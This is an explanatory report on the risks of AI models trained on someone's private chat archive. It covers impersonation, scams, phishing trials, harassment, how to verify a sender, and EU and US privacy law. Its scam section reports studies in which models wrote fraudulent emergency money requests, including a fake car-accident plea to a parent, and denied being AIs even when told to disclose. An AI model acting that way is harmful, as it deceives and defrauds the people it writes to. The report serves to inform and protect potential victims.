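Tom, the owner, could misuse his archive without a model. If he fell out with Nadia, he could publish her messages or forge new ones. People can imitate others quite well unaided. In the human-only rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, the friend posing as someone else won nearly half the time. A model of Nadia would save Tom a little effort on a single forged message. It would help him more if he wanted to write as her to many people, or for weeks, because he would otherwise have to compose every reply himself.

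A former partner is in nearly the same position. Nadia's ex has his own copy of everything she wrote to him, and he knows her well. With a tool like "Ex-partner.skill", he would need very little technical skill to build a model of her. Closeness may help an impostor, but the evidence is limited. In the closest of the ten groups that Wellyanto and colleagues tested, the impostor won all three rounds, but in two other close groups the impostor lost every round.

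A thief gains the most from a model, because a stranger knows nothing about the people in the archive. Reading the 434,085 messages behind the Personal Imitation Game would take about 1,200 hours at ten seconds a message, whereas the game's retrieval system took 1.1 seconds per search. A thief who got only the weights of a fine-tuned model would have Tom's style and some facts about his friends, but couldn't search the messages.

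A model's owner can limit who uses it, or let the person it imitates decide. Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, warns that digital replicas could become "counterfeits" of real people. Before fine-tuning GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, Strasser's team asked his permission and agreed that he would have the final say on who could use the model. Nadia has no such say over Tom's model, and she might never find out if someone stole it.

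A criminal who takes over Tom's messaging account can write in his existing chats, under his name and photo. On many services they can also read his past messages and copy his tone. They may not have long before Tom or a friend notices, but a model could help them work faster by writing to all his contacts at once and mentioning the right shared history to each.

### Models that ask for money

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the models in *IMPersona* would take part in financial deception, such as inventing an emergency to get money. All of them eventually did, including those with explicit safety measures, though many refused when asked directly, according to a footnote.

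In the published example, Claude writes as someone who has been in a car accident and asks their mother for help with more than $2,000 in medical bills. It also apologises about the car, which the parents had helped to buy the year before. A stranger could invent the accident, but would be unlikely to know who paid for the car without access to the message archive.

Shi and colleagues did not report how often each model refused or measure how often a real parent would pay. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. But refusals can protect Tom's friends only if the model detects the fraud, and much of a scam reads like ordinary conversation.

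*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety filters catch romance-baiting, in which scammers build an emotional bond with someone over weeks before steering them into a fake investment. Three widely used filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, flagged none of the conversations. A message from "Tom" asking to borrow £200 until Friday would look just as innocent to these filters.

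### Do personal details make a scam work better?

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest field trial of personalised AI phishing, which covered 7,741 people at a German university. Language models searched for public information about each target and wrote an email based on it. Recipients clicked the link in 10.0% of these emails, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for a generic email written by a person. Emails from a phishing researcher who spent seven minutes on each target had a click rate of 24.2%, though they went to only 100 people.

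The automatic emails cost about three cents each and took 45 seconds to produce. The university's security systems flagged one of 3,949. (The researchers had arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter during the trial itself, so that all of them would arrive.)

Automatic personalisation may be less effective than the headline comparison suggests. Many recipients of the generic emails had no public profile, and they clicked less often. Among recipients with a profile, the click rate for generic emails was between 3.3% and 7.6%. However, the staff had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used only small models that run locally. Both probably lowered the click rates.

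People with the most public information about them clicked least often, and the emails to them made less use of specific facts. A thief with ten years of Tom's chats would therefore not necessarily write better messages than one with a few well-chosen facts. The human expert's success suggests that choosing the right detail matters a great deal, and newer models are probably better at that than the ones in the trial.

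In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details make phishing emails more convincing. They had 180 American workers supply facts about their jobs, then rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written using increasing amounts of this information. The first level used only the workplace, and the fourth included a colleague's name and a shared project. The odds that someone would say they'd click rose by 28% per level, roughly doubling from the first level to the fourth. Emails from a named person who mentioned a real colleague did better than those from a department. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious.

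The participants knew that every email was fake, so their answers don't predict real clicks. The finding about errors still matters for personal models, which sometimes invent memories or bring up real ones at the wrong moment. An old archive can also mislead an impostor. If Nadia changed jobs after Tom exported his chats, a question about her old boss would sound odd.

Success rates in older trials vary widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, which had only 101 participants across four groups, 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated personalised emails. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for a control group. For *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), researchers sent about 9,000 employees of a large university emails that appeared to come from inside it, and roughly 10%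 entered their login details. The second trial is closer to the case of a message from a friend's account, because recipients already trusted the apparent sender.

All these trials used emails, and most measured a single click. Gressel and colleagues studied longer conversations. They had 22 people text with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI. The participants trusted the AI more than the human, and 46% did what the AI asked, compared with 18% for the human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. They had apparently noticed differences without concluding that anything was wrong.

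The study was small, and neither partner posed as someone the participants knew. A friend of Tom's could compare the imitation with his real messages, but would also have years of trust in him.

### Losses to impersonation scams

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total losses reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Investment scams accounted for most of the AI-related losses. This was the first edition to give losses from AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

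| Type of crime | Total losses | Losses where the complaint involved AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | $27.7 million | $1.4 million | 5.2% |

In business email compromise, criminals typically impersonate an executive, supplier or lawyer to redirect a payment. Confidence scams include "distress" calls, in which scammers use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these calls in 2025, and the FBI warns that scammers are starting to imitate close friends too.

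Those losses come from voice cloning, which needs a recording of the person. A personal model writes text, and the FBI gives no separate figure for text messages that impersonate relatives. A scammer could use the model to write what a cloned voice says, and some archives include voice messages that could supply the recording.

The true share of scams that involve AI is probably higher than the complaints indicate. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise AI played a part, and points to the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment scams. The gap alone doesn't show this, because most of those scams might have involved no AI. Gressel and colleagues provide better evidence from interviews with 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, where they found language models already in wide use. But using a general chatbot to write to strangers is very different from training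 one on somebody's private chats.

### Does a trained model make much difference?

Criminals already commit fraud successfully without such a model. In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri received an email that seemed to come from the title company handling a property purchase, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The criminals needed to know about the purchase and write from an address the buyer would believe, but they didn't need to imitate anyone's jokes or spelling. Someone who has taken over Tom's account may likewise need only one short, plausible request.

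A criminal who wants to sound like Tom may not need to train a model either. A capable general model can copy some of his style from the messages visible in the account. Prompting worked much worse than fine-tuning in *IMPersona*, but a newer model with a longer sample of messages might do better, and retrieval can supply the shared history without training.

But the judges in *IMPersona* knew they might be talking to a machine, while most people who receive a message from a friend aren't looking for deception. The participants in the week-long study weren't looking for it either, and they missed clues that they could identify afterwards. An imitation too poor to pass a test might therefore be good enough to get money from someone who is worried and in a hurry.

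A trained model probably adds little to a quick request from a hijacked account, because recipients already tend to trust the account. It should matter more when an impostor has to keep up a conversation with people who know Tom well, especially from a new number they have no reason to trust. No published experiment compares these cases directly.

### Harassment

A model can be used to harass someone without fooling her. Nadia's ex could use a model of her to write insults about her colleagues and circulate them as screenshots. Nadia would know she didn't write them, but her friends might not. He could also flood her with messages in the style of someone she knows. He could do either by hand, but a model makes it easier to continue for months and to include private details that hurt her or make the forgeries believable.

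Nadia would struggle to prove from the style alone that she had not written a message. Strasser reports an experiment in which experts on Dennett saw his answer to a question alongside four from the model trained on his work. They picked his answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Strasser concludes that someone accused of passing off machine-written text as their own may be unable to prove that they wrote it. Nadia would face the reverse problem, because others would attribute a machine's text to her. Her own copy of the chat might help, but it would not settle the matter because she could have deleted messages from it.

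The FBI received 21,557 complaints of harassment and stalking in 2025, up from 11,672 in 2024. Only 763 of the 2025 complaints involved AI, so reported use of AI accounts for less than a tenth of the increase. The figures do not separate fake messages from fake images or other uses.

### What the person targeted can do

Nadia should not rely on feeling sure that it is Tom. In the human-only rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, judges who picked the wrong player were still 72% confident on average, compared with 86% for those who were right.

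Asking "are you an AI?" does not help much. The models in *IMPersona* denied being AIs, and so did the commercial models that Gressel and colleagues tested, even when the researchers explicitly prompted them to disclose it. Special prompts meant to expose the *IMPersona* models also tended to fail, partly because the judges knew only old or famous tricks. The question is also useless if a human criminal is typing.

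Asking about the present exposed the models in *IMPersona* and requires no technical knowledge. But a model with web search can look up last night's score or the weather where Tom lives, so public facts have become a weak test. Private facts may be a weak test too if an impostor has access to Tom's calendar, location or recent messages.

A better question is about something Nadia can check and neither of them has written down, such as what Tom spilled on her sofa on Sunday. If she asks what he can see from his window, a model can answer "just the car park", and she may be unable to check. Old shared memories are also risky because a thief with the archive may be able to look them up. If Tom doesn't answer, that doesn't prove fraud, but it is a good reason not to send money yet.

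Confirming through a second channel is safer than asking any question in the chat. Nadia can speak to Tom in person or call him on a number she already had, since a number in a suspicious message could belong to the impostor. She should place the call herself because an incoming call in Tom's voice could come from a cloning program. If a criminal controls Tom's phone or has moved his number to another SIM card, her call may reach the criminal instead, so before a large payment it is worth checking with someone who is with Tom.

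A call to check whether a message is real only helps if it goes to the person named as the sender. If Tom is misusing a model of Nadia to write to Ben, Ben would need to ask Nadia, not Tom.

Scammers try to leave no time for this. The FBI advises people to resist pressure to act quickly, according to Banner Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI scams bilk Americans of billions* (2026). Anyone who has already paid should contact their bank at once and ask it to recall the money. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop transfers in 3,900 cases and helped freeze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake.

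## Does European data protection law cover a private person who trains on their own chats?

If Tom trains a model on his chats at home and keeps it to himself, European data protection law probably doesn't apply to him. If he publishes the model and someone can get Nadia's details out of it, the law almost certainly does apply. Many other uses fall between these two. No European court or data protection authority appears to have ruled on a model that a private person trained on their own messages. The best guides are therefore older cases about a parish website, a home camera, door-to-door preaching and a YouTube video.

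The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the processing of personal data. Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, and processing includes storing, searching, altering and sharing it. Nadia's messages are her personal data, and Tom's remark about his aunt's MS is his aunt's personal data. Training a model on either is processing. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, who is whoever decides why and how to process the data. Tom decides both, so he would be the controller if the GDPR applied.

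### The household exemption

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not cover processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law, lists correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as examples. The activity must have no connection to a professional or commercial activity.

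The exemption puts an activity outside the GDPR, but it gives Tom no right to use Nadia's messages, and other laws that protect her privacy still apply to him. However, she can't use the GDPR to find out about the model, object to it or have her messages removed, and a data protection authority can't order Tom to delete the model.

The exemption goes back to the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive. According to *Home is where the heart is* (van de Sloot, 2023), the European Commission exempted private use because it seemed unlikely to invade anyone's privacy and because household activities were part of the private life that the law was meant to protect. The Commission's original example was an electronic diary. This helps Tom, because people write about their friends in diaries without asking them. But a personal model can answer Ben's questions and write to him as Nadia,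 which a diary can't, so it is less safe to assume that private use of the model does little harm.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has limited the exemption in several judgments. They concern the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept the same phrase.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), a press release, summarises the earliest case. Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, had made web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. The pages gave names, hobbies and some phone numbers, and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time. Lindqvist was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450). The Court held that the household exemption did not cover her pages because publishing the data on the internet made them "accessible to an indefinite number of people", as quoted by Out-Law News.

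The CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014) concerned a Czech man who had put a camera on his house after repeated attacks on his family and home. The camera recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. A suspect identified with the help of the recordings questioned whether the camera was lawful. The Court ruled that the household exemption must be read narrowly, partly because of the word "purely", and that it does not cover a camera that films even part of a public space. But it also ruled that correspondence and address books are exempt even if they "incidentally concern" other people's private lives.

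*Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (CJEU, 2018) concerned Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who took notes about the people they visited, including those people's religious beliefs. The Court held that the relevant activity is that of the person who processes the data, not that of the person the data describe. An activity is not purely personal if its purpose is to give an unrestricted number of people access to the data, or if it extends even partly into a public space. The preaching was not purely personal because it was directed at people outside the faith and because the preachers passed some of the data to their congregations.

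In *Buivids* (2019), the CJEU applied the same approach to a man who filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube for anyone to watch. It made no difference that he had filmed only once. The Court did not decide whether he had published the video solely for journalistic purposes, which could have exempted him from some of the rules.

These judgments do not set one clear test. Sometimes the Court looks at how many people can see the data, sometimes at where the data came from, and sometimes at the purpose. Van de Sloot points to an odd result: someone whose camera films a neighbour walking past is outside the exemption, but someone who emails a friend a detailed description of the neighbour limping home after an operation is apparently within it, even though the email may reveal more.

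The Court has also never explained "incidentally", which matters for personal models. Nadia's life is arguably incidental when Tom trains a model to write as himself, but it is central when her ex trains one to write as her. In the Ryneš case, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, suggested that personal activities should not "significantly impinge upon the personal sphere of others". The ex's model would probably fail that test even on a home computer, but the Court did not include the test in its judgment.

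### Five ways to use the model

Suppose Tom trains the model on his own computer and uses it only to draft messages, which he edits and sends himself. He has a strong argument for the exemption because he already holds the messages lawfully as private correspondence, nobody else gains access to them, and Recital 18 expressly mentions correspondence, which is what he uses the model for. One objection is that analysing ten years of chats is not correspondence and that the Court interprets the exemption narrowly, but the judgments that rejected the exemption all involved data that came from outside the home or was sent there. The exemption becomes much harder to claim if the archive includes work chats or Tom uses the model in his job.

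If Tom trains the model on a company's servers, he probably keeps the exemption, though the argument is a little weaker. People routinely store private email with companies, and Recital 18 assumes that companies will provide the means for household activities. Sending an archive to one company under a contract is also very different from publishing it. The argument would weaken further if Tom let the company use the messages to improve its own products, because the processing would then also serve a commercial purpose. The company has its own duties in either case.

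Sharing the model with a group chat is harder to judge. Six friends are a definite number of people, and if Tom trained the model only on that group's messages, as Miller did, the others have already seen them. The exemption then seems fairly likely to apply. If Tom trained it on his whole archive, he would be giving the group access to things Nadia had told him alone. A court that only counted people might still accept the exemption because the audience is small, but one that considered the effect on Nadia might not.

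The size of the group matters too, but there is no fixed limit. Van de Sloot asks whether an email to 1,000 friends would still be exempt, which is unsettled in the case law. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, preachers had sent data to their congregations, and the CJEU described that data as accessible to a "potentially unlimited" number of people. A group that anyone can join through a link could therefore fall outside the exemption even if it has only 20 members.

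Tom's claim to the exemption is weaker still for a digital double that answers other people on his behalf. He could argue that the double is just a better autocomplete for his personal correspondence, particularly if it only replies to existing friends about private matters and he approves each message. If he doesn't approve each message, the double may disclose one friend's information to another without Tom having decided to. The double also processes whatever the recipients write back. A court could reasonably describe this as an activity directed outwards from Tom's private setting. If any stranger on Telegram can start a conversation with the double, the audience is indefinite and the exemption very likely doesn't apply.

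An AI double built for work or research would need a legal basis no matter who it wrote to. Wellyanto et al. built a double of one of the paper's authors that chatted only with that author's friends and colleagues. Because the double was part of an academic study, the household exemption would not have covered it if they had run the study in the EU.

The exemption is least likely to cover publishing the model's weights. Anyone can download them, so if they contain personal data, the exemption almost certainly doesn't apply under the Lindqvist and Buivids judgments. The training may also fall outside the exemption if Tom planned to publish from the start, because the Court considers the purpose of an activity. If he trained the model for himself and only later decided to publish it, the training may have been exempt, but the publication would not be. His remaining argument would be that nobody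 can extract personal data from the weights.

### Could the model count as anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in December 2024, explains when an AI model counts as anonymous. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and its opinion guides their investigations but does not decide any particular case.

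A model can never count as anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about people in the training data. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it. A model that imitates someone's writing is very similar, so Tom's model contains his own personal data by design, and a model that writes as Nadia contains hers.

Nadia's position in a model of Tom is less obvious, since he did not build it to provide information about her. The EDPB's general test for models without such a purpose is probably the best guide. It has two parts, and both must hold for every person in the training data:

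- the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model is insignificant;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

Authorities should consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on the training data, the available technology, the cost and time involved, and any other information a person might have. A public model may also need to withstand more tests than one that only a company's employees can use.

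This test is demanding for models trained on chats. A model would fail if someone could extract a third of the phone numbers from it, as in the Enron experiments. A low average likelihood would not be enough either, because the likelihood must be insignificant for Nadia as well as for the 2,000 people who only sent "hey".

To support a claim of anonymity, Tom would need to test the weights directly, since anyone who downloads them can do so. He would have to prompt the model both with ordinary questions such as Ben's and with the text that preceded real messages in the chats, and check the output for diagnoses and affairs as well as phone numbers. Finding no copied passages in randomly generated text would prove very little. He would also need to test whether someone could tell that a particular message was in the training data. The EDPB lists this attack, called membership inference, alongside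 attempts to make a model repeat or reconstruct its training data. Passing these tests would be evidence only against the attacks he had tried.

Tests that count only correct answers may also miss inaccurate personal data. The EDPB notes that it may be possible to extract such data from a model because models rely on statistical inference. If Ben uses Tom's model and it outputs that Nadia has a drinking problem, the statement is about her even if it is false.

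The burden of proof is on the controller. An authority would expect records of what Tom did to reduce the risk, who tested the model, how, and what they found, which few hobbyists will have. If the records did not convince the authority, it could conclude that he had failed in his duty to demonstrate compliance. Tom could not rely on loss masking alone, because the evidence for it is too limited to show that the risk is insignificant.

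None of this helps an owner who uses retrieval, because the program stores the messages as text. Replacing names with codes is also not enough if Tom, or anyone else with reasonable means, can still work out who wrote the messages.

### Finding a legal basis

If the household exemption does not apply, Tom needs a legal basis for the processing. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies*, a training text for data protection professionals, concludes that the legal basis for training an AI system is usually consent or legitimate interests.

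Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A general "sure, use our chats" from Nadia would probably not cover a double that later writes to her colleagues. It would also not cover other people she had written about. She could withdraw her consent at any time.

Legitimate interests require no agreement. The EDPB sets out three steps, and the processing must pass all of them.

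Tom's interest must be lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. An interest in deceiving or harassing someone would not qualify, but wanting help with his messages should, since the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of an interest that may be legitimate.

The processing must also be necessary for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve it. This could be a serious obstacle to using a whole archive. If Tom can get a good drafting tool from chats with a few willing friends, as *IMPersona*'s results with 500 examples suggest, he will find it hard to explain why he needs messages from hundreds of other people. He could correctly argue that more data gives a better likeness, but he would have to show why a drafting tool needs a better likeness.

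Finally, Tom has to weigh his interest against those of his conversation partners, and what they could reasonably expect matters. Nadia told one friend about her diagnosis in a private chat and asked him, in effect, not to spread it. She could hardly have expected him to train a model on it, especially if she wrote the message before such models were common. Telling her now would not settle the matter because, in the EDPB's view, informing people about processing is not enough to make it something they can reasonably expect.

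The balance depends on what Tom does to protect people. The EDPB's examples include:

- replacing names and other personal details with invented ones;
- waiting between collecting the data and using them, so that people have time to object;
- offering an opt-out that requires no reason;
- deleting data on request even when the law does not require it;
- letting people report that the model has repeated their data.

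Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra protection, so Tom can't offer the removal of obviously unnecessary messages as a concession.

A drafting tool trained on filtered chats, with a real opt-out, might pass the balancing test, but a public double with access to everything Nadia ever wrote almost certainly would not. An activity outside the exemption is not necessarily illegal. In Ryneš, the CJEU said that the law could take account of Mr Ryneš's interest in protecting his home and family, after someone had shot at his windows with a catapult. Convenience and amusement weigh much less than that interest.

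### Health and other sensitive information

Article 9 of the GDPR is probably the biggest obstacle. It prohibits processing information about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and several other subjects unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is an exception, but legitimate interests are not. Another exception covers information that the person has clearly made public, which does not include private chats.

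It takes little for information to count as sensitive. The mention of a colleague's injured foot on Lindqvist's website counted as health data. The EDPB also cites a 2023 CJEU ruling that when data is collected in bulk and the items can't be separated at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Almost any long archive contains one. Tom can sort his messages before training, so he could try to remove the sensitive ones, but he would probably miss some.

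The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published for consultation in July, offer a possible way around this. The EDPB thinks an earlier CJEU ruling may help an organisation that incidentally collects some sensitive data while scraping public websites, provided it has taken measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data. Each case still needs its own analysis.

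Tom would have difficulty using this argument. The guidelines cover only private organisations that collect data from public sources. Sensitive information also makes up more than a small part of chats between close friends. Many of the conversations may be about it, and Tom knows it is there. At most, the reasoning might help an owner who had filtered carefully and missed a few messages.

### Notice, objection and erasure

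As a controller, Tom would have to tell people who he is, what he is doing with their data and why, who will receive it, and what rights they have. The rules differ slightly depending on where he got the data.

Article 13, which covers data obtained from the person concerned, probably applies to Nadia's messages because she sent them to Tom herself. It has no exception for cases where informing people would take too much effort. If Tom's mother told him about his aunt's MS, Article 14 applies to that information because it came from his mother, not his aunt. He would normally have to inform his aunt within a month of obtaining it, though it is unclear how to apply that deadline to a message he received years before he had any duties as a controller.

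Article 14 excuses a controller from giving notice when doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB accepts that this can apply to web scraping, but warns controllers not to rely on it routinely outside archiving, research and statistics. The exception would not excuse Tom from telling his aunt, but it might excuse him from tracing a friend's former boss whom someone mentioned once in 2016.

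If Tom relies on legitimate interests, Nadia can object on grounds relating to her situation. He must then stop using her data unless he has compelling reasons that override her interests, which a hobbyist will rarely have. If he relies on consent, she can withdraw it.

She can also ask him to erase data that he has processed unlawfully. The EDPB says that authorities may, if it is proportionate, order a controller to delete part of a training set or, where that is not possible, the whole set or even the model. They can consider whether retraining would solve the problem and what it would cost. Tom can't argue, as a large AI company can, that retraining would cost millions, because removing Nadia's messages and training a new LoRA adapter may take a few hours and a few dollars.

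Erasing the data from the model would not necessarily require Tom to erase the original conversation from his phone, because keeping old messages as private correspondence would still be exempt. If he had published the weights, a deletion order would not remove copies that other people had already downloaded. A company that built a service on one of those copies would have its own duties, including an appropriate check that Tom had not trained the model unlawfully.

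Authorities can enforce these duties against an individual, as the fine against Lindqvist shows. But according to van de Sloot, the impact assessment for the GDPR found that member states often limited or ignored the duties of people who used social networks, and concentrated on the companies that ran them.

### The company that hosts the training

Tom's exemption does not cover a company that trains or runs the model for him. Under the last sentence of Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for processing personal data for household activities. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and under the controller's instructions.

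A company that only runs the training job Tom has set up looks like a processor. If it also uses the messages to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose. It would then need its own legal basis, and Nadia could exercise her rights against it directly. It would also be subject to the prohibition on using her health data.

In the first situation, the processor would normally answer to a controller, but if Tom is exempt, no controller has duties under the GDPR. Van de Sloot asks what the processor's legal status is then, but finds no settled answer. The company should still have to keep the data secure. But if Nadia asked it to delete her messages, it would normally refer her to Tom, who would have no duty under the GDPR to act.

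WeClone's developers only provide software that runs on the user's own computer. If they never receive the messages, they are probably neither controllers nor processors, so the GDPR may not apply to anyone when someone builds and uses a private model entirely at home.

### Proposed changes and the UK

The EU is revising the GDPR. The changes come from a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reduce the cost of complying with digital rules (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

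The Council wants to keep the present definition of personal data and make AI training easier, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). It would also add wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Keeping the definition is good for conversation partners because a narrower one might let more owners argue that pseudonymised messages are no longer personal data.

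Easier rules for AI training could have the opposite effect. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb objected that the Council's text creates "massive loopholes for AI". noyb was concerned about AI companies, but a broader right to train on personal data might also help Tom where the household exemption doesn't apply. How much depends on the final wording, which the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The existing rules apply until the changes take effect.

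The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18 UK GDPR* has the same wording as the EU recital, including the example of correspondence and the sentence about companies that provide the means of processing. The CJEU decided the four cases on the exemption before the end of 2020, when its new judgments stopped binding British courts. Lower UK courts generally still follow those judgments, though higher courts can depart from them. For now, Tom's position would probably be much the same in London as in Dublin.

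## What protection do partners have in the United States and elsewhere?

In the United States, Nadia has almost no legal protection against a friend who trains a model on her messages and keeps the model to himself. She has more if the model reveals a secret, if someone uses it to pose as her, or if a company uses her messages for its own purposes. The country has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so she would have to find a claim in laws written for wiretaps, consumer data, gossip, letters or deepfakes. No American court appears to have ruled on a model that a private person trained on their own chats, so her lawyer would have to argue from older cases.

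### Wiretap and stored-message law

People who object to software that reads messages often call it wiretapping. The federal Wiretap Act applies to texts because its definitions, published by GovInfo, cover the transfer of writing and data as well as sounds. Violations carry up to five years in prison and fines of up to $250,000 for an individual, according to *Privacy*, a Congressional Research Service overview of the law.

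But the act prohibits interception, and federal appeals courts have generally taken that to mean acquiring a message while it is being transmitted. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), an airline executive used other people's logins to read a pilot's private website. The court held that the executive had not intercepted the pages, because they were already in storage. Tom received his messages years before he trained on them, and he didn't need anyone else's login to read them.

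Consent is another obstacle for Nadia, because section 2511 of the U.S. Code (2023) lets a private person intercept a communication if they are a party to it or if one party has agreed. The exception does not protect someone who intercepts a message to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). Nadia's ex could therefore break the law by capturing her messages as they arrived to blackmail her. This limit on the exception doesn't help her against ordinary training on old messages, which involves no interception.

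The Stored Communications Act prohibits unauthorised access to the systems where a service keeps people's messages. It exempts users who open messages intended for them, and it lets the service release a message if either the sender or the recipient consents. Tom would not violate the act by downloading his own archive, but a thief who broke into his account and downloaded it probably would.

About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone in a conversation to consent before someone records or intercepts it. These laws seem more promising for Nadia, but most concern capturing a communication rather than what a recipient later does with his copy. In *State v. Townsend* (2002), Washington's supreme court held that a man who sent emails and chat messages had implicitly consented to the recipient's computer recording them. Anyone who texts Tom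 likewise knows that his phone will keep the message.

An assistant that reads new messages is a harder case. OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin searches stored messages when the user asks, so legally it resembles Tom scrolling through his phone. A program that copied every message on arrival would be closer to interception. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a tax officer who had set his supervisor's email to forward copies to him automatically. Unlike the officer, Tom would be a party to the messages being copied, so his consent would be enough under federal law.

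Washington State law might protect people whose messages are read by a conversation partner's AI model. In *State v. Roden* (2014), a detective holding a suspected drug dealer's phone read an incoming text from one of the dealer's contacts and answered it as the dealer. The state's supreme court held that he had unlawfully intercepted a private communication. If Tom uses a digital double, it also reads Nadia's message and answers under his name, but it has Tom's permission, whereas the detective did not have the dealer's. Nadia could still argue that she agreed to Tom's phone storing her words but not to a company's model reading them before he did.

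In California, much depends on whether a court sees the software as Tom's tool or as an outsider. A party to a conversation generally can't be guilty of eavesdropping on it, and some judges have compared software suppliers to the maker of a tape recorder. A federal judge took a different view in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), where callers said they had not consented to an AI system that businesses used to listen to customer service calls. The judge let the case go ahead because Google was allegedly able to use the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it did.

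On that reasoning, a live assistant that runs entirely on Tom's computer is fairly safe from a wiretapping claim, while one that sends incoming messages to a company with the right to train on them is not. Nadia would still have to show that the company obtained her message in transit, which may be difficult if the assistant reads it only after Tom's phone has received and decrypted it. If she succeeded, she could recover $5,000 per violation under California law. Training on an old export would not count as wiretapping just because the same company hosted it.

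### What state privacy statutes ask of companies

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents rights over their personal information, but only against a "business". That means a for-profit enterprise that decides why and how to process the information and meets at least one of three conditions:

- its annual revenue exceeds about $25 million, a threshold that rises with inflation;
- it buys, sells or shares the information of at least 100,000 consumers or households;
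- it makes at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

Tom meets none of them. Many other states have similar statutes, and some also expressly exempt private use. Virginia's does so in almost the same words as the GDPR.

A large company that hosts personal models may be a business under the CCPA. It would then have to explain what it collects, tell people what it holds about them if they ask, and let them opt out before selling their information. The statute treats the contents of someone's texts as sensitive unless the company was the intended recipient, and consumers can restrict some uses of sensitive information. Since 2025, the statute has also stated that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. A company therefore could not answer Nadia simply by arguing that her diagnosis had become model weights.

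The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer, and her messages came from Tom. She could ask what the company holds about her and ask it to correct errors, but the company could argue that it need not delete what Tom uploaded.

Unless the company uses the messages to improve its own products, it may also argue, as it could under the GDPR, that it only trains the model Tom ordered. Even if the company breaks the CCPA, Nadia can sue only over certain data breaches. For other violations, she depends on the state's attorney general or privacy agency to act.

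Washington State gives health information more protection. Its My Health My Data Act has no revenue threshold, requires consent for many uses of health data, and allows individuals to sue. It applies to legal entities doing business in the state, so it would not stop Tom, but a company that analysed his archive for signs of illness without the required consent could be sued.

### Private claims over a broken confidence

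American privacy torts mostly follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law. The tort closest to Nadia's situation is public disclosure of private facts. She would have to prove that Tom publicized a matter concerning her private life, that this would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and that the public had no legitimate interest in it.

Training alone does not count as "publicity" because nobody learns any private information from it. One message to Ben usually doesn't count either, since publicity means telling the public at large or enough people that the matter is bound to become generally known. Some courts are less strict. In *Miller v. Motorola* (1990), an employee had told a company nurse about her mastectomy, and her colleagues found out. An Illinois court let her sue because disclosure to people with whom she had a special relationship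 could hurt as much as disclosure to strangers. Nadia had kept her MS from her colleagues, so she would have a similar argument if the double told several of them. State law varies, however, and New York does not recognise this tort at all.

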